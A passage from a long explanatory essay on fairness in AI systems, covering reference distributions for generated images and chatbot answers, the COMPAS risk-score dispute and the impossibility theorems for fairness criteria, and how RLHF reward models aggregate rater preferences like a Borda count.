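Maya's example avoids the lottery because everyone in her group loses exactly 10 points, so a pass mark of 60 for her group and 70 for the other is counterfactually fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention this exception but expect real effects to vary from person to person, which is surely right for schooling.

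A defender can answer that the theorem assumes people care only about outcomes such as graduation and diversity. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to affect a decision through an unfair path can accept fewer graduates without contradiction, but can no longer claim that the rule helps the disadvantaged group. The same paper describes a better option for people who mainly want to help that group. The policies that do best on both graduation and diversity set a separate pass mark for each group. These arguments don't apply to invented characters, because they don't compete for places or graduate.

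### Acting as if the world were already just

Fazelpour and Lipton criticised the broader approach in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020). Political philosophers call it "ideal theory" to describe a perfectly just society and judge the actual one against it. Fazelpour and Lipton argued that researchers who try to close the gap between the two can overlook how the injustice arose, who is responsible for repairing it, and what their intervention will do.

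Counterfactual fairness answers the first point fairly well, because it requires a model of how the injustice arose, but it doesn't answer the other two. If the test understates what Maya knows, treating her score as 70 is more accurate. But if her school never taught her some of the material, she still won't know it after her score is corrected, and she may struggle in a course that assumes she does.

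Kusner and colleagues discuss a similar problem in lending. A bank could lend to female and male business owners as if prejudice didn't exist, but if customers continue to avoid businesses owned by women, more of those businesses will fail. The bank would then bear the cost of the customers' prejudice. Kusner and colleagues reply that the loans could still help more women's businesses succeed, which might weaken the prejudice over time. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about the actual economy, and the loans could also leave some women with debts they can't repay.

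A defender of correction can accept that the corrected number is sometimes the wrong basis for a decision. Knowing that poor schooling lowered Maya's score by 10 points is useful even if the college leaves her score at 60 and offers her a place with a term of extra teaching.

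## Doing without a single target

Outputs can be judged against a single distribution, such as the workforce, equal shares, the resident population or a corrected world. Some people think it is a mistake to look for a single target, because a history teacher, a novelist and a pollster want different things from the same model. They propose showing several answers at once, guaranteeing each group a minimum, letting users choose the target, or choosing it according to the purpose of each request.

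### Showing the range of answers

In Wu and Bodhwani's made-up case about whether a city should close more streets to cars, 50% of people want a broad expansion of car-free streets, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep access as it is. Under distributional pluralism, the chatbot would favour keeping access as it is in one answer out of five. Under Overton pluralism, every answer would present all three positions, however common each is. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

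With Overton pluralism, two people who ask the same question no longer get opposite advice by chance. It works especially well when the list of answers is short and closed. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point to translation software that offers both versions. The user picks one, so nobody has to decide what share of doctors should be women.

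Most questions have no such list, so someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. They can't decide by popularity because, as the vaccine example showed, a false belief can be more common than the correct one. Experts would help with vaccines, but they have no special authority on how to weigh drivers' convenience against quieter streets.

Wu and Bodhwani want people to support or validate the positions, because a model that produces many different answers may invent some positions and miss others. Their survey of research up to October 2026 found only four works on Overton pluralism that met its criteria. All four looked at a population as a whole, so there is little evidence on whether the range includes the views of particular countries or groups.

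An answer also has to divide its space among the positions. Three equal paragraphs would suit the question about car-free streets, but equal space would mislead readers if 97% of people held the same position. The chatbot could state the percentage of people who hold each position, but then it would need a reference population again.

### A minimum for each group

A picture of one doctor can't show a range of doctors, but a rule can apply to a whole set of pictures. A textbook publisher that needs 200 pictures of pupils might require that at least ten show a child who uses a wheelchair. Many different sets would meet this standard, so it doesn't specify a target distribution.

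Zheng and colleagues point out that such a rule must specify which groups it covers, how high the minimum is, and how to divide the remaining share. The table applies different rules to the four groups from the equal-shares example:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares | 60% | 30% | 8% | 2% |
| 10% minimum, taken from A and B in proportion to their size | 53.3% | 26.7% | 10% | 10% |
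| 10% minimum, taken only from A | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Average of population shares and equal shares | 42.5% | 27.5% | 16.5% | 13.5% |

The two 10% rules treat C and D identically but differ by more than three percentage points for B.

The last row follows a setting that Nizam and Davis (2026) built in *Who Defines Fairness?* to test how precisely they could control an image generator. With *m* groups, the setting gives each group at least 1/(2*m*), or 12.5% here, so it works as a minimum, but it moves A much further from its population share than a 10% rule does.

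A minimum probability for a group doesn't guarantee that anyone from it appears. If each picture has a 10% chance of showing someone from D, about 35% of sets of ten pictures will show nobody from D. The textbook publisher can count the finished pictures, but that doesn't help a company whose users each ask for one or two.

### Letting the user choose

Nizam and Davis don't try to find the correct target. Their system takes one from the user:

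1. The user picks equal shares, statistics for a place such as the United States or the world, or their own percentages.
2. If the user wants statistics, OpenAI's GPT-4o supplies them with sources and a confidence score. In the example for "doctor", it returns 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other.
3. The software writes a prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and divides the pictures among the prompts. About 10 of 50 pictures would use that one.
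4. The software records the target and its sources, so that people can compare them with the results.

The researchers tested the system on 30 occupations and classified skin colour into six types. Without the system, the two darkest types made up less than 2% of the people a version of Stable Diffusion showed in high-status jobs and more than 48% of those in low-status jobs. When the target was equal shares for the racial groups, their share of high-status jobs rose to 30%.

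They also scored how far the pictures were from having a third each of light, medium and dark skin. The score adds up the squared differences, so it is 0 for a perfect match and 0.67 if everyone falls in one band. It fell from 0.129 to 0.030 on average, and the scores for three other generators improved by 69% to 91%. Two earlier methods made the balance worse, with scores of 0.378 and 0.335. Asking the generator for dark skin changed the pictures a lot, while asking for light skin changed them very little.

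These results show that users can shift the mix in the direction they want, but they don't show that a user who asks for the actual make-up of American doctors will get it, because the workforce targets use racial categories and the measurements use skin tone.

Users can also choose targets that others would find objectionable. As a stress test, the researchers set a target of 80% Black people for high-status jobs, and 43 of 50 pictures showed the darkest skin type. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that someone could use the system to exclude a group. A developer who wanted to prevent this would have to decide which targets to forbid.

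The system has an option for "demographically neutral" pictures, which ignores population statistics. Unless the user enters something else, the option's target is an equal share (16.7%) for each of the six skin types. The system uses the same target for prompts without reliable statistics, such as "a smiling person".

The default matters because most people probably never change it. Nizam and Davis don't study how users choose, leaving that to later research. If, for example, one user in 20 changed the setting, and everyone made the same number of pictures, the default would still apply to 95% of the pictures.

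On matters of opinion, users can ask for a particular perspective, such as one that prioritizes access for people with limited mobility. Wu and Bodhwani call this steerable pluralism and stress that the answer must represent the perspective faithfully. The model that greatly exaggerated Russians' disapproval of sex between unmarried adults responded to the instruction but misrepresented their views.

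### Letting the purpose decide

The request often indicates what the user needs. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) divides requests into objective ones, which call for accuracy, and subjective ones, which call for variety. "Which group has the highest crime rate in the U.S.?" is objective. In one subjective scenario, a security guard has to judge which of four people is least likely to have been involved in shoplifting, knowing only their names, ages, genders and races. Huang and colleagues think a model should choose at random here.

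They prove that a model can't maximise accuracy and variety on the same questions. They measure variety by entropy, scaled so that it is 1 when the model gives every option equally often and 0 when it always gives the same one. If each question has *k* options and the model is right with frequency *a*, its variety can be at most

$$\frac{-(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{k-1} - a\log a}{\log k}$$

With four options, a model that is right 25% of the time can have a variety as high as 1. The limit falls to about 0.31 at 90% accuracy and to 0 at 100%. A model can still do well on both kinds of request if it can tell them apart.

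The researchers tested six language models and four image generators with 19 American statistics. GPT-4o answered 96% of the factual questions about gender correctly, but only 55% of those about race. The image generators did little better than guessing on facts. On subjective questions, all six language models scored above 97 out of 100 for fairness. But a model that chose a man every time would get full marks, because treating every question alike counts as fair even if the answers never vary.

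Sorting requests by purpose can also be contentious. A defender of base rates could say that the guard is asking a factual question about who was involved, and that even weak statistical evidence should count. Huang and colleagues would call that overgeneralising from a group to an individual. Both sides agree on the guard's purpose, so knowing the purpose doesn't settle their disagreement.

### When groups should be treated differently

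Wang and colleagues use "difference awareness" to mean a model's ability to treat groups differently when the question requires it. For example, a chatbot that says the American military draft applies equally to men and women is wrong, even though the answer might sound fair.

Their benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 questions. Four sets are about facts, such as whether a clothing shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab. (American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.) The other four are about values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. In each set, 1,000 questions call for singling out a group and 1,000 call for treating both groups the same.

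Let *A* be the number of questions in the first half on which the model picks the right group, and *W* the number in the second half on which it wrongly singles out a group. The two scores are

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A+W}$$

A model with 900 of each would score 0.9 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness, because it singles out groups whether or not it should. Random guessing would score about a third on both.

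Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two popular earlier benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new questions. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased nearly always lowered their difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say, after such an instruction, that neither gender was.

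Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models often fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They retested the value questions with a prompt that first asks whether group membership matters and then asks for the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got these results:

| Topic | Right group picked, asked directly | Right group picked, two steps | All questions correct, asked directly | All questions correct, two steps |
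|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped assumptions | 17% | 42% | 57% | 69% |
| Offensive remarks | 27% | 44% | 60% | 69% |
| Representation in jobs | 77% | 90% | 60% | 52% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 56% | 68% | 61% |

The two-step prompt made the model single out the right group more often on every topic, but overall accuracy fell on two of them. For jobs, in the first step the model classified 97% of the questions as calling for different treatment, although only half did. Its accuracy was 52%, barely above the 50% it would have got by always treating both groups the same.

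People can also reject the answers that the benchmark counts as correct. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts, White ones or neither, and the expected answer is Black. An opponent of affirmative action would choose neither. Wang and colleagues accept that values differ, so they let users choose which sets to apply and advise against averaging the scores. The expected answer also depends on whether Black Americans are underrepresented in the job, and judging that requires a reference distribution.

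### Accuracy and diversity in pictures of the past

Adding diversity to pictures of the past can conflict with the facts, as it did in Gemini's images in 2024. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured this conflict with 756 cases. Each case named a historical event, a role in it, and the racial groups or genders involved, based on Wikipedia. Two people checked a sample and found about 93% of its labels correct.

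The researchers asked generators for pictures of the participants, with and without an instruction to show diverse people. Software then sorted the faces into seven racial categories, and the score was the share of categories that a picture correctly included or left out. DALL-E 3 scored 64.9% without the instruction and about 56.5% with it. When a language model first added retrieved facts about the participants to the prompt, the score rose to between 68% and 70%, higher than without the diversity instruction. Much of the conflict therefore came from missing information. The remaining errors are large, although the software may have mislabelled some faces.

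*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tested image generators for too much diversity as well as too little. Most showed too little, and many attempts to fix this changed traits that the prompt had specified. Methods that accounted for context, including some that used a language model to rewrite the prompt, struck a better balance between too little diversity and too much.

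Looking up the facts works only if they are available. *Synthetic History* (2025) examined pictures of general activities in broad historical periods, for which it could not establish reliable demographic figures. It instead used a language model's estimates to find the largest discrepancies, and it warns that these estimates carry the model's biases.

### Where a comparison is still needed

The case against a single target for every use seems sound. A translator can offer both pronouns, a history teacher can ask for historically accurate soldiers, and a publisher can count wheelchairs, all without agreeing on a target for fictional chief executives.

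However, a person who types "a doctor" gets one picture, and over millions of requests those pictures have a distribution even if nobody chose it. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that when prompts didn't specify demographics, software classified more than 96% of the people generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 as white. This shows how narrow the defaults of newer models can be, though the study didn't test historical accuracy.

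A developer can tell whether to raise or lower a share without choosing a single target, as with the model that made 90% of its chief executives women. A share above 96% is too high compared with American residents, the world's population, or equal shares for any list of two or more racial groups. People who favour any of these three targets would want it lowered, and would start to disagree only as it approached the share among American residents.

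## Why fairness criteria for decisions conflict when base rates differ

A court's forecast about a defendant can turn out to be wrong, unlike a picture of an invented doctor. There are several reasonable ways to compare forecasts with outcomes. When two groups have different base rates, forecasts that score equally for both groups on one comparison usually score unequally on another.

The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using a questionnaire that doesn't ask about race. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with later arrest records, counting any score above 4 as high risk. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as high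 risk. Among those who did have a new arrest, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. By ProPublica's figures, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with that rating were arrested again. Other researchers found that the scores were approximately calibrated within each group. ProPublica and Northpointe had each reported correct figures about the same defendants.

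### Why equal reliability produces unequal false alarms

Suppose a tool flags the people it considers likely to reoffend. Three rates describe how well it does:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who don't reoffend that the tool flags anyway.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders that it flags.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

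ProPublica compared error rates, which measure how often the tool wrongly rated people with the same outcome, while Northpointe compared predictive values, which measure how often people with the same rating had the outcome it predicted.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how these rates depend on one another. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*:

1. *pN* people reoffend, and the tool correctly flags TPR × *pN* of them.
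2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. If PPV is 70%, that is three false flags for every seven correct ones.
3. Multiplying the two gives the number of false flags.
4. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR$$

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, only the first factor can differ, and it is larger for the group with the higher base rate. Here is an example in which both PPV and TPR are 70%:

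| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Reoffenders with a flag | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone with a flag | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| False flags | 150 | 90 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

Among people who would not reoffend, the tool flags those in Group 1 at more than twice the rate of those in Group 2. It flags 50% of one group and 30% of the other, so it also fails demographic parity.

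Each criterion uses a different reference distribution. Demographic parity compares the group mix of flagged defendants with that of all defendants, half of whom are in Group 2. Equal false positive rates would require the false flags to have the same group mix as the defendants who don't reoffend, but Group 2 makes up 58% of those defendants and only 37.5% of the false flags. Equal predictive values require the false flags to have the same group mix as all the flags, which they do, because Group 2 makes up 37.5% of both.

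A developer can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. If PPV stays at 70%, lowering Group 1's false positive rate to 12.9% also lowers its TPR to 30%, so the tool misses 350 of the group's reoffenders instead of 150. The developer could instead give both groups a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 20%. Then 78% of the people flagged in Group 1 would reoffend, but only 60% of those flagged in Group 2, so a judge who treated all flags alike would be too harsh on Group 2. Demographic parity requires flagging the same share of each group. If that share were 40%, then even with perfect knowledge of who would reoffend, the tool would have to miss at least 100 reoffenders in Group 1 and flag at least 100 people in Group 2 who would not reoffend.

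### The impossibility theorems

Chouldechova's formula implies that a tool cannot have the same PPV, FPR and TPR in two groups with different base rates unless it never flags anyone wrongly. Such a tool has a PPV of 100% and an FPR of zero in both groups, however many reoffenders it misses, so its predictions don't have to be perfect.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar theorem for tools that give probabilities instead of flags. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

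The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of people who don't reoffend and *y* the average score of people who do. Calibration makes each group's overall average equal its base rate, so with base rates of 50% and 30%,

$$0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3$$

The first equation gives *y* = 1 − *x*. Substituting this into the second gives 0.4*x* = 0, so *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. Every reoffender must have a score of 100% and everyone else 0%, which is perfect prediction. If both base rates were 50%, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions, including a score of 50% for everyone.

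Neither theorem depends on how anyone makes the forecast, so replacing the software with experienced judges would not avoid the conflict. But the theorems don't justify every gap in error rates. The recorded base rates in Broward County were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. If COMPAS's PPV and TPR in each group had matched its overall values (61.4% and 62.6%), those base rates would have produced false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. The actual rates of 45% and 23% were further apart because the tool also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

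### Arrests and offences

All these calculations treat a new arrest as a new offence. Chouldechova warns that this may be misleading, since American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some defendants with no new arrest probably reoffended without getting caught. If police are more likely to catch reoffenders from one group, the recorded base rates can differ even when the groups reoffend at the same rate.

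Suppose 60% of the people in both Group 1 and Group 2 reoffend, and police arrest five-sixths of the reoffenders in Group 1 but only half of those in Group 2. The recorded base rates will then be 50% and 30%, as in the table. A tool could be perfectly calibrated against arrests and still wrongly rate Group 1 as more likely to reoffend.

Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions people make about such records. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the records accurately reflect the trait that matters. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike in that trait, even if their records differ. Maya's corrected test score relies on the second assumption.

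In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) connect each assumption to a criterion. They say a tool amplifies a disparity if its output differs more between groups than the trait itself does. They look for criteria that prevent this without ruling out a perfect predictor.

If the groups are alike beneath the records, the true gap is zero. Any difference in the share of people flagged is then an amplification, so the tool has to satisfy demographic parity. If the records are accurate, equal error rates are enough. The share of a group that the tool flags is FPR + *p*(TPR − FPR), so when both groups have the same error rates,

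$$\text{gap in flags} = \text{gap in base rates} \times (TPR - FPR)$$

If two groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, the gap in their flag rates can't exceed the gap in their base rates. With a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%, a 20-point gap in base rates becomes a 10-point gap in flag rates. Demographic parity would be the wrong test here because it would reject a perfect predictor, which flags each group at its base rate.

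Equal predictive values don't prevent amplification under either assumption. A tool could flag 990 people in Group 1 and 10 in Group 2, chosen so that about half of the flagged people and about 30% of the unflagged people in each group reoffend. This tool would pass Northpointe's test even though its flags mostly indicate which group a person belongs to.

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption holds exactly in practice, so they also let a share α of the recorded gap be real. If half of a 20-point gap is real, the tool's output may differ by at most 10 points between groups. They cite evidence that police arrest black Americans more often than white Americans who commit the same crime. This is a good reason to think α is below 1 for arrest records, but it doesn't show that α is zero.

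Whether records count as accurate also depends on what they are used to predict. In *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, Dunkelau and Duong (2022) apply the accurate-records assumption to software that identifies struggling students, although they accept that grading can be biased. They reason that a student's final average follows from grades that teachers have already given, fair or not. The assumption makes sense for finding students who need help to graduate, but it would not work if a university wanted to know how much each student had learned.

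### Hedden's coins

The theorems look less troubling if some of the conflicting criteria aren't requirements of fairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further, arguing that of eleven proposed statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness.

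Hedden imagines giving each person a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then sending people at random to one of two rooms. A program reads each label, reports it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. Suppose the results match the labels exactly:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
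| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

The program seems perfectly fair because it ignores the rooms and uses the best possible evidence about each coin. The base rates are equal, but the program still violates every criterion on Hedden's list except calibration, because Room A has mostly clear cases and Room B has mostly close ones, which are harder to predict. If a fair program can violate a criterion, that criterion isn't necessary for fairness.

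Hedden argues separately for calibration. If a score of 70% meant a higher risk for one group than for another, anyone using the score would have to interpret it differently depending on a person's group. But he doesn't think calibration is sufficient for fairness, and he accepts that violating the other criteria can be evidence that something is wrong. The tool that flagged 990 people in one group and 10 in the other shows why calibration isn't sufficient. It could give everyone it flagged a score of about 50% and everyone else about 30%, and still be calibrated in both groups.

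He also distinguishes the forecast from how people use it. A fair forecast can contribute to an unjust result, and the best remedy may be to reform the courts or adjust the risk level at which they detain people, without changing the scores.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that a defendant's score is based on how other people behaved, whereas a coin's label describes only that coin. Researchers can estimate a 50-year-old's chance of dying of cancer within ten years only by observing other 50-year-olds, because each person lives through those years once. Viganò and colleagues argue that judging someone this way conflicts with a right to be treated as an individual, and that fairness may therefore require extra protection against harmful errors, such as equal error rates.

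Hedden partly answers this by replacing the coins with real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan. If borrowers are assigned to rooms at random, an accurate program can still have different error rates in each room without being unfair to anyone because of their room. But, as Hedden acknowledges, rooms have no history of oppression and don't affect how people behave. The coin example therefore refutes the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but leaves open whether fairness requires equal error rates across racial or gender groups.

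Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, questions the special status of calibration itself. People belong to many groups, and a score that is calibrated for some of them can be wrong for others. Suppose everyone in four groups of equal size has a score of 70%:

| | Men who reoffend | Women who reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 80% | 60% |
| 30 or over | 60% | 80% |

The score is calibrated for men, women, younger people and older people, but wrong for all four combinations of sex and age. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. A judge who learns that the score is calibrated by sex still doesn't know what a score of 70% means for a woman of 25. Hu identifies this as the reference class problem, which also arises when a developer must choose which executives "a CEO" refers to.

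COMPAS scores were approximately calibrated by race but not by sex. Of the people COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5% of the women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

Hu's argument weakens the claim that calibration guarantees that a score means the same thing for everyone. It doesn't show that miscalibration is harmless, since a court that knows its scores overstate women's risk has a clear reason to correct them. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that violating calibration between groups is unfair in some cases but not in others, so nobody can settle the general question with a single example.

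### When close is good enough

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few people would insist on in practice. Suppose a tool has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20% in two groups with base rates of 32% and 30%. Its positive predictive values will be 62% and 60%, a difference hardly anyone would call unjust. With base rates of 50% and 30%, they would be 78% and 60%.

COMPAS falls between these cases. If its error rates in both groups had matched its overall rates, its predictive values would have been about 67% for black defendants and 56% for white ones. The groups would then have differed by 11 points in predictive value instead of about 20 points in each error rate. Chouldechova suggests that accepting unequal predictive values may be the best option in some cases, and shows that allowing even a small difference makes many more combinations of error rates possible.

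Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose replacing calibration with a weaker condition called Spanning, which keeps some of calibration's useful properties and is compatible with equal error rates even in nontrivial cases. Someone who thinks fairness requires full calibration would still see this as a concession.

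### What better records could settle

Some of the disagreement about COMPAS is factual. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the data had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive rates, because those depend only on people with no new arrest.

Researchers could also compare arrest records with confidential surveys about offending or with victims' reports. If police had caught five-sixths of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other, calibration against arrests would be a poor defence of the tool. If police had caught the same share of reoffenders in both groups, unequal enforcement would not explain the recorded gap.

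Even if perfect records showed base rates of 50% and 30%, equal predictive values would still conflict with equal error rates. Friedler and colleagues note that "we're all equal" can also be a moral position, that an institution should treat groups as equal because their differences result from circumstances outside people's control, such as bad schools. Defenders of counterfactual fairness reason similarly. Someone who holds this moral position could accept every figure in the records and still reject the higher detention rate for Group 1.

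In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) argues that the supposed conflict between treating similar individuals alike and equalising results for groups comes from unstated moral and empirical assumptions. Stating them would help here too, because a court could then investigate the empirical ones, though it would still have to choose between the moral ones.

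The court also has to decide how much worse it is to release someone who reoffends than to detain someone who wouldn't have. Chouldechova cites estimates ranging from 2.6 times as bad to more than 15 times. If the ratio is *c*, detaining a person with risk *p* makes sense when *cp* is greater than 1 − *p*, or

$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

At a ratio of 2.6, the court would detain anyone with a risk above 28%. At 15, it would detain anyone above about 6%, including many more people who would never have reoffended. Crime records can help estimate the harm that released defendants cause, but they can't determine how much weight to give an innocent person's freedom.

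## Whose preferences count when human judgments are combined

A court can check a forecast against what a defendant later does, but usually no later event shows whether a chatbot's advice on wording a condolence letter or its answer to a question about immigration was right. Developers therefore rely on people's judgments, which RLHF combines into one score for each answer. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that this training acts as a voting rule, often without anyone examining the values built into it.

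The model's outputs depend on who the raters are, which answers they compare, and how often the model gave each answer before it was trained on those comparisons. Each of these is a distribution that shifts the outputs towards itself, as a target would, but developers seldom argue that any of them is the right target.

### The people who judge

OpenAI was unusually open about whose preferences it used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote in 2022 that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), which quotes this passage, reports that OpenAI chose annotators partly by how closely their rankings of answers matched the researchers' own, and tended to reject applicants who agreed less than 75% of the time.

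Screening raters for agreement with the researchers makes sense if the raters' job is to apply the researchers' standards to more answers than the researchers have time to read, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls extension. It is harder to justify if the raters should represent the public. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants like blunt answers, as the researchers do, and 40 like gentle ones. If the screening removes 20 of those 40 and none of the other 60, support for gentle answers falls from 40% among the applicants to 25% among the remaining raters.

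Google published less about its early Gemini models. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), the company considered gender, age, and racial and ethnic diversity for some of its data projects, but it didn't make clear whether those projects included collecting preferences, and it gave no details of how it screened raters.

Some recorded choices may not be preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from the wording of the question. In their analysis, removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This probably gives cleaner data, but it also changes who is judging. If people who feel torn about an issue answer less consistently, the remaining raters will look more certain than the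 public is.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer *a* has a score *r(a)*, and the probability that a rater prefers *a* to *b* is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

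Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Let *n(a,b)* be the number of times raters compared *a* with *b*, and *p(a,b)* the share of those comparisons that *a* won. At the best fit, a small change in any score no longer helps, which gives one condition for each answer *a*:

$$\sum_b n(a,b)\,P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sum_b n(a,b)\,p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for *a*, and the right side is the number *a* actually had. These totals must match for every answer, but the model's prediction for a particular pair can be wrong.

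If every pair of answers appears equally often in the data, the scores rank the answers by their total number of wins. Suppose answer A has a higher score than answer B. The model then gives A a better chance than B of beating any third answer, and a better than even chance of beating B, so it predicts more total wins for A. Since the predicted and actual totals match, A also has more actual wins.

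Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count. Each voter ranks the options, and an option gets one point for every option below it on each ballot, so its total is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins across all voters. The ranking is an exact match for the Borda count only when there is plenty of data and each answer has a separate, freely adjustable score.

### Why red beats blue

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can override a majority. In its example, five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The last column gives the predictions of the Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their comparisons.

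| Pair | People who prefer the first colour | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red or green | 5 of 5 (100%) | 82% |
| Blue or green | 3 of 5 (60%) | 78% |
| Red or blue | 2 of 5 (40%) | 58% |

Red has seven wins, blue has six and green has two, so red gets the highest score. Blue is the favourite colour of three of the five people, but the model predicts that 58% of people would choose red over blue. The model gives each colour a single score, so it can't score red below blue while also predicting that red always beats green and blue only narrowly beats green.

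Further training can turn this small lead into a certainty. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small Google model, Gemma 2 2b, on 2,048 comparisons drawn from a population with these preferences, and it answered "red" nearly every time. When they left green out of the comparisons, it answered "blue", even though nobody's opinion of red or blue had changed.

Red is still a reasonable choice because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over divisive ones. Critics reply that the method therefore rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

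The Borda count also roughly accounts for how strongly people feel. The two people who prefer red rank green between red and blue, which suggests that they strongly prefer red to blue. This is weak evidence, though, because the gap in their rankings depends on green being on the list.

### Which answers the raters compare

The winner also depends on how often each pair comes up. Suppose the data contain *w* red–blue comparisons for every red–green comparison and every blue–green comparison. The conditions for red and blue are then

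$$w\,P(\text{red beats blue}) + P(\text{red beats green}) = 0.4w + 1$$

$$w\,P(\text{blue beats red}) + P(\text{blue beats green}) = 0.6w + 0.6$$

If red and blue have the same score, each beats the other half the time and both have the same chance against green. The two left sides are then equal, so the right sides must be equal too:

$$0.4w + 1 = 0.6w + 0.6, \qquad \text{so } w = 2$$

When *w* is greater than 2, meaning that red–blue pairs are more than twice as common as each of the other pairs, blue's total is larger. This is possible only if blue has the higher score, so blue leads even though the five people's preferences have not changed.

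In practice, a language model usually generates the answers that raters compare, so how often it gives each answer affects which pairs they see. If the model answers red 40% of the time, blue 40% and green 20%, and the developer pairs its answers at random, red–blue pairs are exactly twice as common as red–green or blue–green pairs. Red and blue then tie, but red wins if the model gives green more often.

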